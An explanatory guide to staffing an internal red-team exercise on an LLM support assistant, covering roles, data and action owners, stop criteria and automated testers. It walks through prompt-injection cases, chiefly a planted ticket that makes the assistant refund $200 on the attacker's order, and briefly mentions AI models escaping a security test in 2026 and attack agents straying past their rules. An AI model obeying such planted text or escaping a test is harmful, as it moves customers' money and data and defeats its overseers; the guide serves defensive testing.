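# Staffing an internal AI red-team exercise: roles, rules, test accounts, telemetry and the power to halt

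## What an internal LLM red-team exercise is

An internal LLM red-team exercise is an authorised, time-limited attempt by an organisation to attack its own language-model application as an adversary would, within aims and limits agreed beforehand. A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. After suitable training, its continuations read as answers or follow instructions. Companies build these models into software that reads private records and triggers real transactions. The exercise is meant to find failures before outsiders do, and it can also show whether the staff who monitor the system would notice an attack.

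*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours when they simulated the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency gave the name "red teams" to groups that tested the security of classified computer systems.

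### The application and the model inside it

An LLM application is a language model together with its instructions, the data it can retrieve, the tools it can call and the software around it. Suppose a company runs a customer support assistant that can read past support tickets and customer records, send email, change a customer's address and issue refunds of up to $200. A taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), depicts the typical business application with the same parts: a model, a software layer that passes text in and out, outside data sources, and outside applications that the model's output can trigger.

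The model only produces text. When a customer complains about a broken kettle, the surrounding software assembles one text from the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and record, a few similar tickets and a description of the available tools. The model returns more text. If that text follows an agreed format, such as the name of the refund tool followed by an order number and an amount of $40, the software treats it as a request, runs whatever checks the engineers have built and passes it to the payment system. This is a tool call. The software then adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. NIST calls applications that loop in this way "agents".

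The $200 limit looks the same from the chat window whether it is set in the payment code or only in the system prompt. A limit in the payment code holds whatever the model writes, while one in the system prompt holds only as long as the model follows it.

Prompt injection works because everything reaches the model as text, so an attacker can supply words that the model follows as an instruction, even though the attacker has no authority to give one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. This is an indirect injection because the candidate never uses the system himself. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction in.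 The ticket archive is an obvious route for an attack on the support assistant. Somebody files a ticket whose text tells the assistant to email out account details, and the assistant retrieves it three weeks later while helping another customer. The attack harms that other customer, which NIST notes is common with indirect injections.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never reads data as a command. David C argues that no such fix may ever exist for language models, because they only predict the next piece of text and have no internal distinction between instructions and data. He says the damage could be as bad as anything an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools. This is one specialist's hedged judgement, but NIST also describes designing applications on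 the assumption that a model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it. A tester's finding therefore includes both how the model misbehaved and what the surrounding software then allowed to happen.

### Attackers, defenders and the people who supervise both

A NIST glossary defines the three parties to an exercise. It describes a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an enterprise. The group is meant to demonstrate the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders, and the second is easy to forget. If a red team testing the support assistant reports twelve bad refunds but not whether anybody in the company would have spotted them, it has demonstrated only the first.

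The defenders are the staff who detect and respond to attacks. In the NIST glossary's entry for *blue team*, they do this over a significant period, in realistic working conditions and under rules that a neutral group monitors. The entry also covers specialists who assess a customer's network and recommend fixes, often before any red team arrives. Those specialists are not defenders in an exercise, because nobody is attacking while they work.

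The neutral group is the control group, which the glossary calls the white team. One definition in NIST's *White Team* entry describes a referee that helps write the rules, enforces them and prevents operational problems. Another describes the small circle of people who know in advance about an unannounced test and keep it within its scope. A company that tests its assistant without warning the security staff needs the same few people to do both jobs, because only those who know about the test can tell whether a refund was obtained by a tester or a thief.

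### Neighbouring kinds of test

Everyday use of the term now differs considerably from these definitions. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry defines it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and with the system's developers, and doesn't mention an adversary. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as a third-party evaluation, which on a strict reading would exclude internal exercises.

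In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied six public cases, including GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming covered, who should do it or how to report it. Two of the cases ran for six or seven months, while crowdworkers elsewhere had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some of them kept returning to whatever harmful output was easiest to produce. Every case found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that gestures towards red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verge on security theater". They could only study what developers had chosen to disclose, and their cases concern models and chatbots, so the survey is best read as a history of the term.

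Much of the work they catalogued consisted of prompting a bare model for harmful text. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaks of private information. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that some experts think prompt hacking is more like software stress testing than traditional cyber red-teaming. Prompting a bare model is useful, but it would miss the support assistant's worst failures. For example, "Refund $200 to order 1182" is harmless as a sentence, but it becomes a failure because the instruction came from a planted ticket and the order belongs to the person who planted it. A tester who sees only the model's words can't know either fact.

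A conventional penetration test is closer to a red-team exercise. Its testers try to defeat a system's security features, and under one of NIST's definitions of *penetration testing*, they often launch real attacks on real systems and data. Realism therefore doesn't reliably distinguish the two, although NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, does use it that way, stating that penetration testing may be mostly laboratory work while red-team exercises reflect real-world conditions. The target is a better way to tell them apart. NIST's entry for *red team exercise* describes an attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, and an assessment of the organisation as well as its systems. Suppose a tester talks the assistant into ten refunds of $200 each. The tester hasn't stolen a password or bypassed an access control, and the assistant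 had permission to make every payment. A penetration tester with a narrow brief could report that the security features held, even though the refund process failed.

In practice, the line between an LLM red-team exercise and a penetration test depends on the exercise's brief. A firm that tests AI agents for clients, and so has an interest, wrote on Mondaq that testing agents is like full-scope penetration testing, except that an attacker can get the agent to help compromise itself.

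A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as write working attack code or finish a long task unaided. Evaluators try to get the model's best performance, whereas red-teamers try to make an application fail. Feffer and colleagues found the two already mixed up in the Bing Chat case, where some early "red-teaming" was open-ended exploration of the underlying model's abilities. The difference also matters for newer evidence, because several of the 2026 test incidents arose in capability evaluations where the model was the attacker. In a red-team exercise on a support assistant, by contrast, the model is part of the target.

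### The case for testing the whole system

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a 2025 position paper by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, argues that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming. Most AI systems wrap one or more models in many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker goes for the weakest layer, whichever kind it is. A team that tests only the model, or only the software, is therefore not imitating an attacker. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. However, a system can be secure even if one of its components is not, provided there are proper controls around that component. If prompt injection has no cure, a company has to rely on such controls.

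The paper's evidence for a gap between the two fields comes from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage (the preparation before any attack), scanning for weaknesses, or exploiting ordinary software. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. These counts cover only publications, and a researcher who attacks a model in her own laboratory has nobody to negotiate rules with, so the counts are weak evidence of what companies do privately. The paper also shares three authors with the 2024 survey, so it should not count as wholly independent evidence.

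Sinha and colleagues describe an opposing view, held by some researchers, that AI differs in kind from other software. These researchers want separate disclosure centres and bug-bounty programmes for AI, and fear that a cybersecurity framework would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. The reply is that attackers take the easiest route, whatever the field is called. That reply seems sufficient for a company with a support assistant, because the dispute is largely about institutions and the company needs people who understand models and people who understand networks either way.

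Majumdar and colleagues separate "micro-level" red teaming of the model from "macro-level" red teaming of the system, which they spread over seven stages from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They regard red teaming as a collaborative exercise in critical thinking that brings together technical staff, policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the system will be used, and they criticize AI companies for testing systems after they have built them. By that standard, an exercise on a finished support assistant comes late. It can still show that the assistant should never have had a refund tool, but by then a budget and a launch date depend on it. A time-limited exercise cannot replace the earlier questioning, but a company that won't undertake all seven stages still has reason to use a mixed team.

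The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, makes the whole-system view easier to apply by dividing it into four areas to examine: the model, the implementation, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour as it runs.

### Why attackers alone are not enough

Once the test covers the whole application, it can affect other people's data and money. Suppose a tester plants a ticket, and the assistant responds by emailing one customer's address to another and paying out $200. The exercise needs someone with the authority to expose those records to the test, someone to find the email and payment in the logs, and someone to work out whether the fault lay in the system prompt, the retrieval of old tickets or a missing check in the refund code. It also needs someone who can stop the assistant's emails, because those already in the queue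 can still go out after the tester stops typing.

Professional testers settle much of this before they attack. The firm writing on Mondaq first maps the test accounts, the data the test may touch, the prohibited actions, the stop conditions and the route for reporting urgent findings. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, the host organisation defines the scope and desired outcomes and provides reasonable legal protection, while the red team contributes its experience, follows the rules and stays within bounds. That division suits an outside team working for a client. Inside one company, several people each hold part of the host's authority. For example, the manager responsible for customer records usually has no authority over refunds.

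For the support assistant, the cast might look like this.

| Role | Who it is at the company | Part in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Test lead | A senior security tester | Plans the exercise, directs the testers and answers for the results |
| Testers | Two colleagues and an automated attack tool | Carry out the attacks |
| Application engineer | A developer who maintains the assistant's prompts and tool code | Explains what happened and repairs it |
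| Security engineer | The person who looks after logins, network rules and logging | Knows which controls surround the assistant |
| Defenders | The security monitoring staff | Detect and respond to attacks |
| Data owners | The support manager for the ticket archive; the customer-accounts manager for the records | Decide how the test may use the data |
| Action owners | The finance manager for refunds; the customer-accounts manager for address changes; the communications manager for email | Answer for what the assistant sets in motion |
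| Environment operator | A platform engineer | Runs the test environment and can stop it |
| Control group | The head of security and the company's lawyer | Know the whole exercise and supervise it |

The customer-accounts manager appears twice, once for the records and once for address changes, because whether the assistant may read an address during the test and whether it may change one are separate decisions. AI developers often use "operator" to mean a company that deploys their model in a product. Here, the environment operator is a person who works directly on the test system and can disconnect the assistant from the payment and email services while the testers are still working.

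## Test leads and testers

How well the test lead and testers do depends partly on their skill and partly on their position in the company. If they report to the manager launching the product, they may find it hard to tell that manager it fails.

### The lead's work, from decision to report

The test lead's first job is to find out which decision the exercise will inform. Suppose the company has built the support assistant's refund tool but hasn't switched it on for customers. Managers could launch it with the $200 limit, cut the limit to $50, or have an employee approve every refund. To choose, they need to know whether tricking the assistant leads to a payment, how often it does, and whether anyone notices. A report that testers tricked the assistant wouldn't be enough, because managers should already expect that.

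The decision also determines how much proof the testers have to collect. A 2025 red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute distinguishes between pointing out a possible attack, giving evidence that it would probably work, and confirming that it does. For the refund decision, the testers have to get as far as triggering a payment in the test system. OWASP suggests counting vulnerabilities and rating their severity, but adds that the real measure of success is whether the exercise tested the agreed use cases and attack scenarios. The lead should give this coverage more weight than the count, because testers who need many findings will collect easy ones, as some crowdworkers did in the cases that Feffer and colleagues surveyed.

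Next, the lead chooses the scenarios. AISI Japan distinguishes a risk scenario, which describes what could go wrong and the harm it would do, from an attack scenario, which describes how an attacker would make it happen. To write a risk scenario, the person planning the attacks explains the application's weak points to colleagues. Data scientists and security staff estimate whether each attack is feasible and how far the damage would spread. The development manager and the company's risk managers then estimate the harm to the business. The team keeps the attacks that are most likely to succeed and those that would do the most harm.

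An attack scenario has up to three stages to test. With a planted ticket, the testers check whether the ticket gets past any filters and into the model's input, whether the model responds with a refund call, and whether the payment software carries out that call. If the attack fails only at the payment software, the managers have some reason to trust the payment check, even though the model misbehaved.

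The test lead cuts the list of attack scenarios to fit the time and budget, and drops any that raise ethical or legal problems. AISI Japan recommends describing high-risk scenarios in the report even if nobody ran them. Otherwise, managers may assume an attack failed when no one tried it.

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends assigning specialists to particular harms and, once the application has taken shape, assigning people to particular features. The lead can swap assignments between rounds to get a fresh view of each problem, but has to allow time for people to learn the new task. Testers need to know how long to spend, how to record what they find and whom to ask for help. Microsoft advises the planners to stay on standby during testing in case testers have problems such as being unable to log in.

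AISI Japan treats the prepared attacks as a starting point and expects testers to modify scenarios or add new ones as they learn how the system responds. The lead can approve a new wording for a planted ticket immediately. But if a tester discovers that the assistant can also read internal staff notes, the lead has to get the data owner's consent before the team uses them, because nobody has agreed to expose that data. The lead should record each change and the reason for it, so that readers of the report can tell what the team planned from what it discovered during the exercise.

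Findings are harder to judge than in conventional security testing because the same attack can work once and then fail. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* recommends repeating attacks for this reason. Suppose a planted ticket triggers a refund one time in 20, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it five times has a 77% chance of seeing no refund (0.95 to the fifth power). After 15 attempts, the chance is still 46%, and it takes about 60 to bring it below 5%. A thief who can file tickets for free can easily make that many. The lead should therefore record the number of attempts with every result, including the failures.

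The lead also decides how serious each finding is. OWASP offers four levels, from critical (needs immediate attention) to low (minor issues to track), and expects each business to define its own. It is best to set these levels before the attacks start. If the company has already agreed that any payment to an attacker is critical, the developers can't argue later that $40 is too little to matter.

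Microsoft warns against using red-team examples to measure how common a harm is. Twelve bad refunds show that skilled testers could obtain them, but are weak evidence of how many the company would issue in a month. The company needs to measure that separately, and can use the findings to help. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body, Microsoft used examples from weekly red-team sprints as seeds for much larger measurement datasets.

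AISI Japan wants the team to agree beforehand who will be told about urgent flaws that can't wait for the report. Engineers can also use the records afterwards to replay an attack and check that a repair works. OWASP released a newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* for public comment in 2026. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it, teams following the manual turn successful attacks into automatic tests for later versions of the system and into monitoring rules for the defenders.

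### Why the lead should not be the only person who can halt

The lead should be able to halt the exercise, but at least one other person needs the same power. The lead wants results, and an attack may become interesting just as it starts to get out of control. If the assistant begins emailing real customers, the lead has to weigh a promising finding against the harm to those customers, and shouldn't have to do that alone.

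The lead mostly sees the testers' side of the exercise, while the environment operator can see the queue of outgoing emails. An automated tester may also run overnight while the lead is asleep. AISI Japan asks the red team to agree, before the attacks begin, on criteria for stopping or continuing. With such criteria, the operator can act without first persuading the lead that something is wrong.

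### The skills testers need between them

Testers need to know how to attack an application, how language models behave and how the business works. Few people are good at all three. On the support assistant, an application tester would check whether the refund tool accepts an order number that belongs to another customer. Someone who knows models would try different wordings of a planted ticket and recognise when a model that has refused is likely to comply on another attempt. An experienced support agent would know that the company sometimes refunds cheap items without asking for them back, and that thieves look for this kind of policy.

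Published guides differ on whom to recruit, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says there is no clear consensus on the skills and resources red-teaming requires. The table compares three of the guides.

| Contribution | Microsoft | OWASP | AISI Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | People with an adversarial mindset and security-testing experience | Penetration testers and specialists in adversarial machine learning and prompting | An attack planner/conductor, independent of the development manager |
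| Knowledge of the AI system | AI experts | AI engineers who understand the system's design and deployment | Data scientists; the development manager supplies system information |
| Knowledge of the business | Experts in the product's field, such as medical staff for a healthcare chatbot | Domain specialists and business stakeholders, as collaborators | Domain experts, from outside if necessary |
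| The ordinary user's view | Users who took no part in development | No separate role in the team list | Invented user profiles, which help the team write scenarios |
| Social and legal questions | Social scientists | Ethics and social-science skills in the team; legal and compliance staff as partners | Specialist lawyers and people from varied cultures, where the application calls for them |
| Links to the rest of the company | Key stakeholders receive regular short reports | Risk, information-security and incident-response teams | Senior management, company-wide risk managers and people who know the interfaces with connected systems |

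Microsoft's planning guidance is mainly about harmful content, which explains why it includes social scientists and ordinary users. An ordinary user might find that the assistant gives bad advice about a faulty kettle, which a security tester would probably never ask about. AISI Japan's list is a better fit for an assistant with a refund tool because the list includes people who understand the connected systems. OWASP's list is the most detailed on skills. It names seven competencies, including technical writing, but one person can cover several.

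A small company can therefore manage with few people. The two colleagues testing the support assistant might be a web-security tester and a developer from another product who knows language models well. Neither knows how customers abuse refunds, so the lead could borrow a support agent for the scenario meetings and again to judge the findings.

### Whether testers should come from outside the build team

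The argument for independent testers is that people who build a system together share blind spots. The developer who connected the ticket archive thinks of old tickets as reference material, so he is unlikely to test whether the system could treat one as an instruction. His teammates reviewed the design and saw nothing wrong with it, so adding more of them to the test wouldn't help much.

Builders have an interest in their system passing, because a serious finding means extra work and perhaps a missed launch date. This can influence even an honest builder, who may give up after the third failed attempt or dismiss a strange refund as a glitch. If the exercise is supposed to find what the builders missed and report it even when it is unwelcome, the testers should come from outside the build team.

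The conclusion is more convincing for some tasks than for others. Shared blind spots matter most in choosing scenarios, and a stake in the system passing matters most in judging findings. A builder who only types in attacks someone else designed can do little damage. AISI Japan's rule fits this reasoning, because it requires the attack planner to be independent of the development manager but sets no such condition for the data scientists and domain experts who help.

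The main objection to using outsiders is that they don't know the system. In a two-week exercise, they could spend the first week discovering that the assistant can change addresses. A real attacker might have months to find that out, so the test becomes less realistic. Outsiders may also report normal behaviour, such as a refund that company policy allows, as a failure.

The remedy for both problems is to give independent testers information without giving the builders control. Under AISI Japan's guide, the development manager shares information about the system and stays involved throughout, while the attack planner remains independent. The testers ask for system diagrams and details of the existing defences, and can test some components with inside knowledge and others without it. For the support assistant, one tester could start with only what a customer sees while the other reads the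 system prompt and the tool code. The application engineer would answer their questions but wouldn't choose scenarios or grade findings.

Testers should write their first scenarios before the engineer briefs them, because the briefing can pass on the engineer's blind spots. If a company has nobody suitable outside the build team, AISI Japan suggests hiring a third party, under an agreement that covers confidential information and forbids subcontracting.

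### What red teamers report about their position

Both premises are about how people behave at work, which Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) investigated in *Organization Matters* by interviewing 17 people in China who did red-teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. They recruited through platforms such as LinkedIn and WeChat, and then through the participants' own contacts. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, then held 15 more, which lasted 46 minutes on average. Of these 15 participants, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming companies and two worked on government projects. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

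Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it began just before release. By that point, fixing a serious flaw is expensive, and Ren and colleagues found that organisations resisted hearing about such flaws. One tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that they should "let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later. (The blue team in these accounts often includes the developers, so it is broader than the defenders in the support-assistant exercise.) Another tester's team broke into a weather-prediction system, paused the sensors that fed it and fabricated disaster warnings. Leaders at first thought the warnings might be useful for social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

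Both men were outsourced testers, so coming from outside the build team didn't protect them. This suggests that the premise about builders' interests is too narrow, because bosses and clients may also want a pass. Independence depends on who pays the testers and who receives the report. AISI Japan recommends running the exercise under senior management, which helps only if the executive in charge isn't the one who promised the launch date. The weather case gives another reason to agree on stopping criteria in advance, because without them it is hard to tell a halt for safety from a halt that prevents an embarrassing finding.

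The study has less evidence on blind spots. One interviewee, a university researcher, thought that company testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative. In another case, a manager told testers to avoid attack methods already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers had already fixed them, which the testers could have checked.

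Ren and colleagues also report that junior testers often met more resistance when they tried to get findings accepted. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Since testers are often junior, this is a good reason for the lead to be fairly senior. Testers who had to review violent or sexual material also described a psychological burden, usually with no formal support. At one company, managers gradually moved the work on pornographic output to women. A lead who includes such material in an exercise should plan who will have to look at it.

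Interviews can show that these pressures exist and how testers experience them, but not how common they are, particularly when participants recruit one another. The boss who hinted that the other side should win might remember the conversation differently, and nobody compared how many flaws independent and dependent testers found in the same system. Most interviewees had less than a year's experience, and the study was about harmful content, sometimes tested against official lists of banned keywords. A European retailer testing its refund tool works under different rules, but it can still guard against the same pressure with simple measures, such as giving the lead a direct line to a senior manager outside the product team.

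### How Google combines two red teams

Large companies can employ specialists in each kind of attack. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes a dedicated AI red team that works regularly with Google's conventional one. The team begins an exercise by defining an imagined attacker's abilities and goals, then works out what that attacker would target. Some attacks on AI first require access to an internal system, so the conventional team may break in and then let the AI team finish the attack.

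In a test of the support assistant, a conventional tester might take over an employee's account and use it to edit the ticket archive. The AI tester would then write the ticket that makes the assistant pay out. Either tester working alone might report a moderate problem and miss how the two problems combine.

This is Google's own account, by its director of red teaming and a company editor, and it gives no count of the flaws that the joint exercises found and separate ones would have missed. Few companies testing a single application could staff two teams anyway. It may be more useful for them to know that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require advanced mathematics. Fabian and Rosenblatt regard an attacker's way of thinking as the most important asset, and most conventional red teams already have it. A company with a good security tester can therefore start with that person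 and add someone who knows models.

### Automated testers

AISI Japan's guide distinguishes two kinds of automated tester. A conventional attack tool runs prepared attacks from a database. It is quick and repeatable, but it can't adapt to a particular system. An AI agent receives a goal and a strategy, and writes its own attacks. It may find a route that experts missed, but instructing it well takes skill. The guide recommends using automated tools to find promising techniques, which human testers then develop into attacks on the whole application.

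The tools produce many false positives. Suppose one of them tries 500 versions of a planted ticket overnight and reports 40 successes because the assistant replied 40 times that it had issued a refund. A tester checks the payment log in the morning and finds three payments. The other 37 replies might still be worth reporting as false statements to customers, but they are a different problem from theft. Microsoft says that models used to judge results can recognise hate speech but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

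Working testers have been cautious about automated tools. In Ren and colleagues' main round of interviews, 11 of the 15 people had high hopes for such tools but were reluctant to rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester did use ChatGPT to reword false information in many ways, and his whole team adopted the method. The study appeared in November 2025, so these opinions are about older tools. By March 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt were reporting that Google was putting a lot of effort into AI for red-teaming, partly because real attackers already use it to work faster and at larger scale.

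Each automated tester needs a named person responsible for it, who sets its goal and limits, watches it while it runs and checks its findings before they go into the report. An agent told to obtain a refund by any means may try a route that the rules forbid, and it can't take the blame or explain itself to an angry customer. Making the whole red team responsible is too vague, because each member may assume that a colleague is watching.

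The responsible person also has to make sure the tool stops. If someone scheduled it to plant tickets every night and then went on holiday, it would keep planting them after the exercise ended, and the defenders would then have good reason to treat it as a real attack.

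## Engineers, data owners and action owners

A tester who gets the support assistant to pay a $200 refund may need other staff to explain what happened. The application engineer can explain why the assistant paid, the security engineer can identify the login the payment went through, and the action owner can say whether the company can recover the money. Before the exercise, the action owner and the data owner also decide what it may touch.

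### The application engineer

A wrong refund looks the same in the chat window whether the model followed a planted ticket, misread the refund policy or mixed up two orders. The application engineer can find the cause by reading the full text that the software sent to the model. He knows how the software assembles that text, how it picks old tickets and what it checks before passing on a tool call.

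The engineer's work starts before the attacks, with a list of the application's parts. Appsecco's *AI red teaming for LLM applications*, a guide from a firm that sells such tests, calls for an inventory of models, prompts, data sources, tools, user roles and the actions the tools trigger. AISI Japan adds the permissions of each plug-in (an add-on that gives the model more functions), because an attacker can do more damage through a plug-in with too many permissions.

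The engineer also has to make failures repeatable, which is hard when the model's output varies and, as AISI Japan notes, the systems around it keep changing. New tickets reach the support assistant every hour, so a search that finds the planted ticket on Monday may miss it on Tuesday. For each successful attack, the engineer should save the system prompt, the retrieved tickets, the tool results, and the model's version and settings. With these records, the engineer can replay the failure without depending on the search, and test the search separately.

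The engineer needs the same replays to check the repair, and five clean runs aren't enough to show that it worked if the refund originally appeared in only one run in 20. In AISI Japan's scheme, the development manager is responsible for the repair plan, while the engineer would normally make the repair.

### The security engineer

The payment system receives only a request from a login, without the conversation that led to it. The login is usually a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. If the assistant uses one service account for every customer, the payment log shows that the assistant asked for a refund but not for which customer. The security engineer can match the payment to a conversation by its time and order number. She also knows what else the login can access and which network routes lead out of the test system.

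Job titles can mislead when choosing staff for the exercise. In NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, which US federal agencies use, a systems security engineer belongs to the development team and designs the system's protections. A system administrator manages user accounts, and a security officer often handles daily security. The exercise mainly needs the administrator's and security officer's knowledge, preferably from someone who didn't design the assistant's logins and so has no reason to defend them.

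### What the two owners decide

The data owner decides which records the assistant and the testers may see during the exercise. The role is close to NIST's *information owner*, an official with authority over specified information who sets the controls on how people collect, process, share and dispose of it. SynAc's *data owner* entry, which quotes an internet security glossary, is less useful for an exercise because it makes the owner an organisation, and a tester with an urgent question needs a person to ask. Washington State Department of Corrections' *Data Owner* entry says that data owners typically don't include the staff who maintain the computer system. Being able to open every ticket in the archive doesn't entitle the database administrator to offer them to testers.

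NIST also defines a system owner, who is responsible for a system from procurement to disposal and decides, together with the information owner, who may use it. For the support assistant, this might be the product manager. She can decide to include the assistant in a test but has no authority over the customers' records or the company's money.

The action owner decides which operations may actually run, up to what limit, and how the company will undo them. No published standard seems to define this role. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) lists 19 roles, but action owner is not one of them, and in offices the phrase ordinarily means someone who has taken on a task after a meeting. NIST's closest equivalent is the mission or business owner, a senior executive responsible for a line of business. At a retailer, that could be the head of online sales, who may not know how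 to recover a mistaken refund. An action owner is responsible for one operation and should know it in detail.

Advice on who should hold this authority is inconsistent. NHIMG, a trade group that deals with the logins and permissions of software, says on one page that the business system owner decides what an AI agent may do and is responsible for any harm to the business. On another page, it says application teams decide which tool calls need approval. A developer can explain exactly what a refund call does, but the finance manager bears the losses, so she should make the decision.

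Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a proposal for security teams that use AI agents, has the most detailed model for that decision. Each task has a row in a table that lists the person who answers for it and the date the permission expires. The row also sets a separate level of independence for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. At the lowest level a person does all the work, and at the highest the agent acts alone and a person reviews the results later. Zeltser says the same table could cover an agent that pays invoices, so it should also suit one that issues refunds.

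Under this scheme, a refund counts as spending and an email counts as sending. An address change counts as a deletion rather than ordinary writing, because it overwrites the old address, and Zeltser counts an action as a deletion if undoing it depends on a saved copy. The assistant can change the address back only if the old one was saved, so before the test the customer-accounts manager should find out whether the company keeps old addresses, and where.

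The finance manager needs to limit the total refunded as well as the size of each refund. If an automated tester makes 500 attempts overnight and one in 20 works, the assistant pays out 25 refunds, or $5,000 at $200 each. She might insist on simulated payments, or allow five real ones to an account that the company controls. Either way, the payment code has to enforce her limit, because the human testers may be asleep while the attempts run.

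### Why permission to read is not permission to act

The support manager lets the assistant read old tickets to give better answers. The finance manager lets it issue refunds because some customers deserve them. Together, these permissions make it possible for a stranger's old ticket to trigger a refund, which neither manager has agreed to.

A data owner considers who will learn what, while an action owner considers what will change, who will pay for it and whether the company can reverse it. Permission to read data should not give software permission to act on it, just as a call-centre employee may read customers' bank details for years without gaining any right to move their money.

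Some commercial products already separate access to data from permission to act. Zeltser notes that Outlook's permission to read and write mail does not include permission to send it, although some of Gmail's broader permissions combine reading and sending. According to its *Agent tool governance* documentation, GitLab sorts an agent's tools into read, write and delete, and lets administrators allow each one, require approval or block it. Those categories suit a software project but are too coarse for an assistant that pays out money, because issuing a refund and editing a comment would presumably both count as writes.

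The data owners and action owners still need to decide together. Zeltser warns that instructions hidden in untrusted text can trigger any action an agent can take alone. Where an agent reads such text, he recommends that a person approve every action that would be costly or hard to reverse or, failing that, tighter limits on what the agent can do. The safe setting for refunds therefore depends on what the assistant reads, and the finance manager needs to know that it reads tickets written by strangers. The support assistant has two data stores and three actions, so the test lead can take each of the six combinations to the two owners concerned and ask, for example, whether text from the ticket archive may influence a refund.

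Sometimes a single operation involves both kinds of authority. An email containing a customer's account details sends a message and discloses a record. Zeltser's rule for combined actions is to apply the stricter of the two settings. For this email, the customer-accounts manager and the communications manager would both have to agree.

### One planted ticket and the questions it raises

Suppose a tester uses a test account to file a ticket about a broken kettle. The ticket ends with an instruction for the assistant to refund $200 on order 1182, which belongs to the same account, whenever it handles a complaint about a kettle. The next day, a second tester plays a different customer and complains about a kettle. The software retrieves the planted ticket, the model writes a refund request for order 1182, and the test payment system issues the refund.

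The lead asks the application engineer why the software accepted a refund on someone else's order. The engineer finds that the refund code checks whether the order exists and whether the amount is within $200, but not whether the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. Adding that check stops this attack, but a thief could still open a chat in his own name and talk the assistant into refunding his own order.

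The security engineer has to determine whether the payment system could have blocked the request by itself. It couldn't, because every request comes from the same service account. She can change the connection so each request carries the customer's identity. The payment system can then refuse any request where the identity doesn't match, even if someone later breaks the check in the refund code.

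The support manager has to decide whether the model should ever see one customer's words during another customer's conversation. He could restrict the assistant to summaries written by staff. That might make its answers worse, and he can best judge whether that matters.

The finance manager has to decide whether any refund should go out before an employee reviews it. If she requires approval only for refunds above $50, a thief can still collect smaller sums, so she also needs to know how many refunds one person could get in a day. If the finding had gone only to the application engineer, the company would probably have added the ownership check and treated the problem as fixed.

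Some findings involve no faulty code. Suppose the company refunds cheap items without asking for them back, and a tester claims 30 of these refunds through 30 accounts. The assistant has followed the policy every time, so the engineers have nothing to repair. NHIMG suggests that the product team may have to decide whether behaviour is acceptable when the system is working as designed. For refunds, the finance manager should have the final say, because she owns the policy that a thief would exploit.

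### Hard cases

**A shared data store with several owners.** The ticket archive might contain billing disputes, staff notes and messages in which customers mention an illness. NIST notes that one system may hold information from several owners. Each owner can decide about their own part, or they can appoint one person to decide for all. UNT System (2026), which runs public universities in Texas, requires information owners to put any such delegation in writing.

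Dividing the archive only works if the software can keep the parts separate. If the personnel manager refuses access to the staff notes, the application engineer has to say whether the ticket search can exclude them. If it can't, the refusal has to cover the whole archive until the engineer builds a filter.

The engineer's inventory may reveal a tool that no manager has heard of, such as one that issues discount vouchers and that a developer added for a demonstration. The team should switch the tool off for the test until someone accepts responsibility for it. They should also report it as a finding before anyone attacks it, since the customer version may have the same tool. To find the right owner, the lead can ask who would have to explain 1,000 mistaken vouchers to the chief executive. Gaps like this may be fairly common. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training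 organisation, in which 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security tasks as informal, with no policy. Because the survey covered security work, it is only a rough guide to customer service.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a security test and reached Hugging Face, an AI development platform. According to TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, then gave companies similar advice, telling them to assign responsibility for AI systems to someone who will respond when those systems behave unexpectedly. The model was the attacker in that test, but the advice to name someone also suits the support assistant. However, naming one person for the whole assistant is not enough if that person has no authority over refunds.

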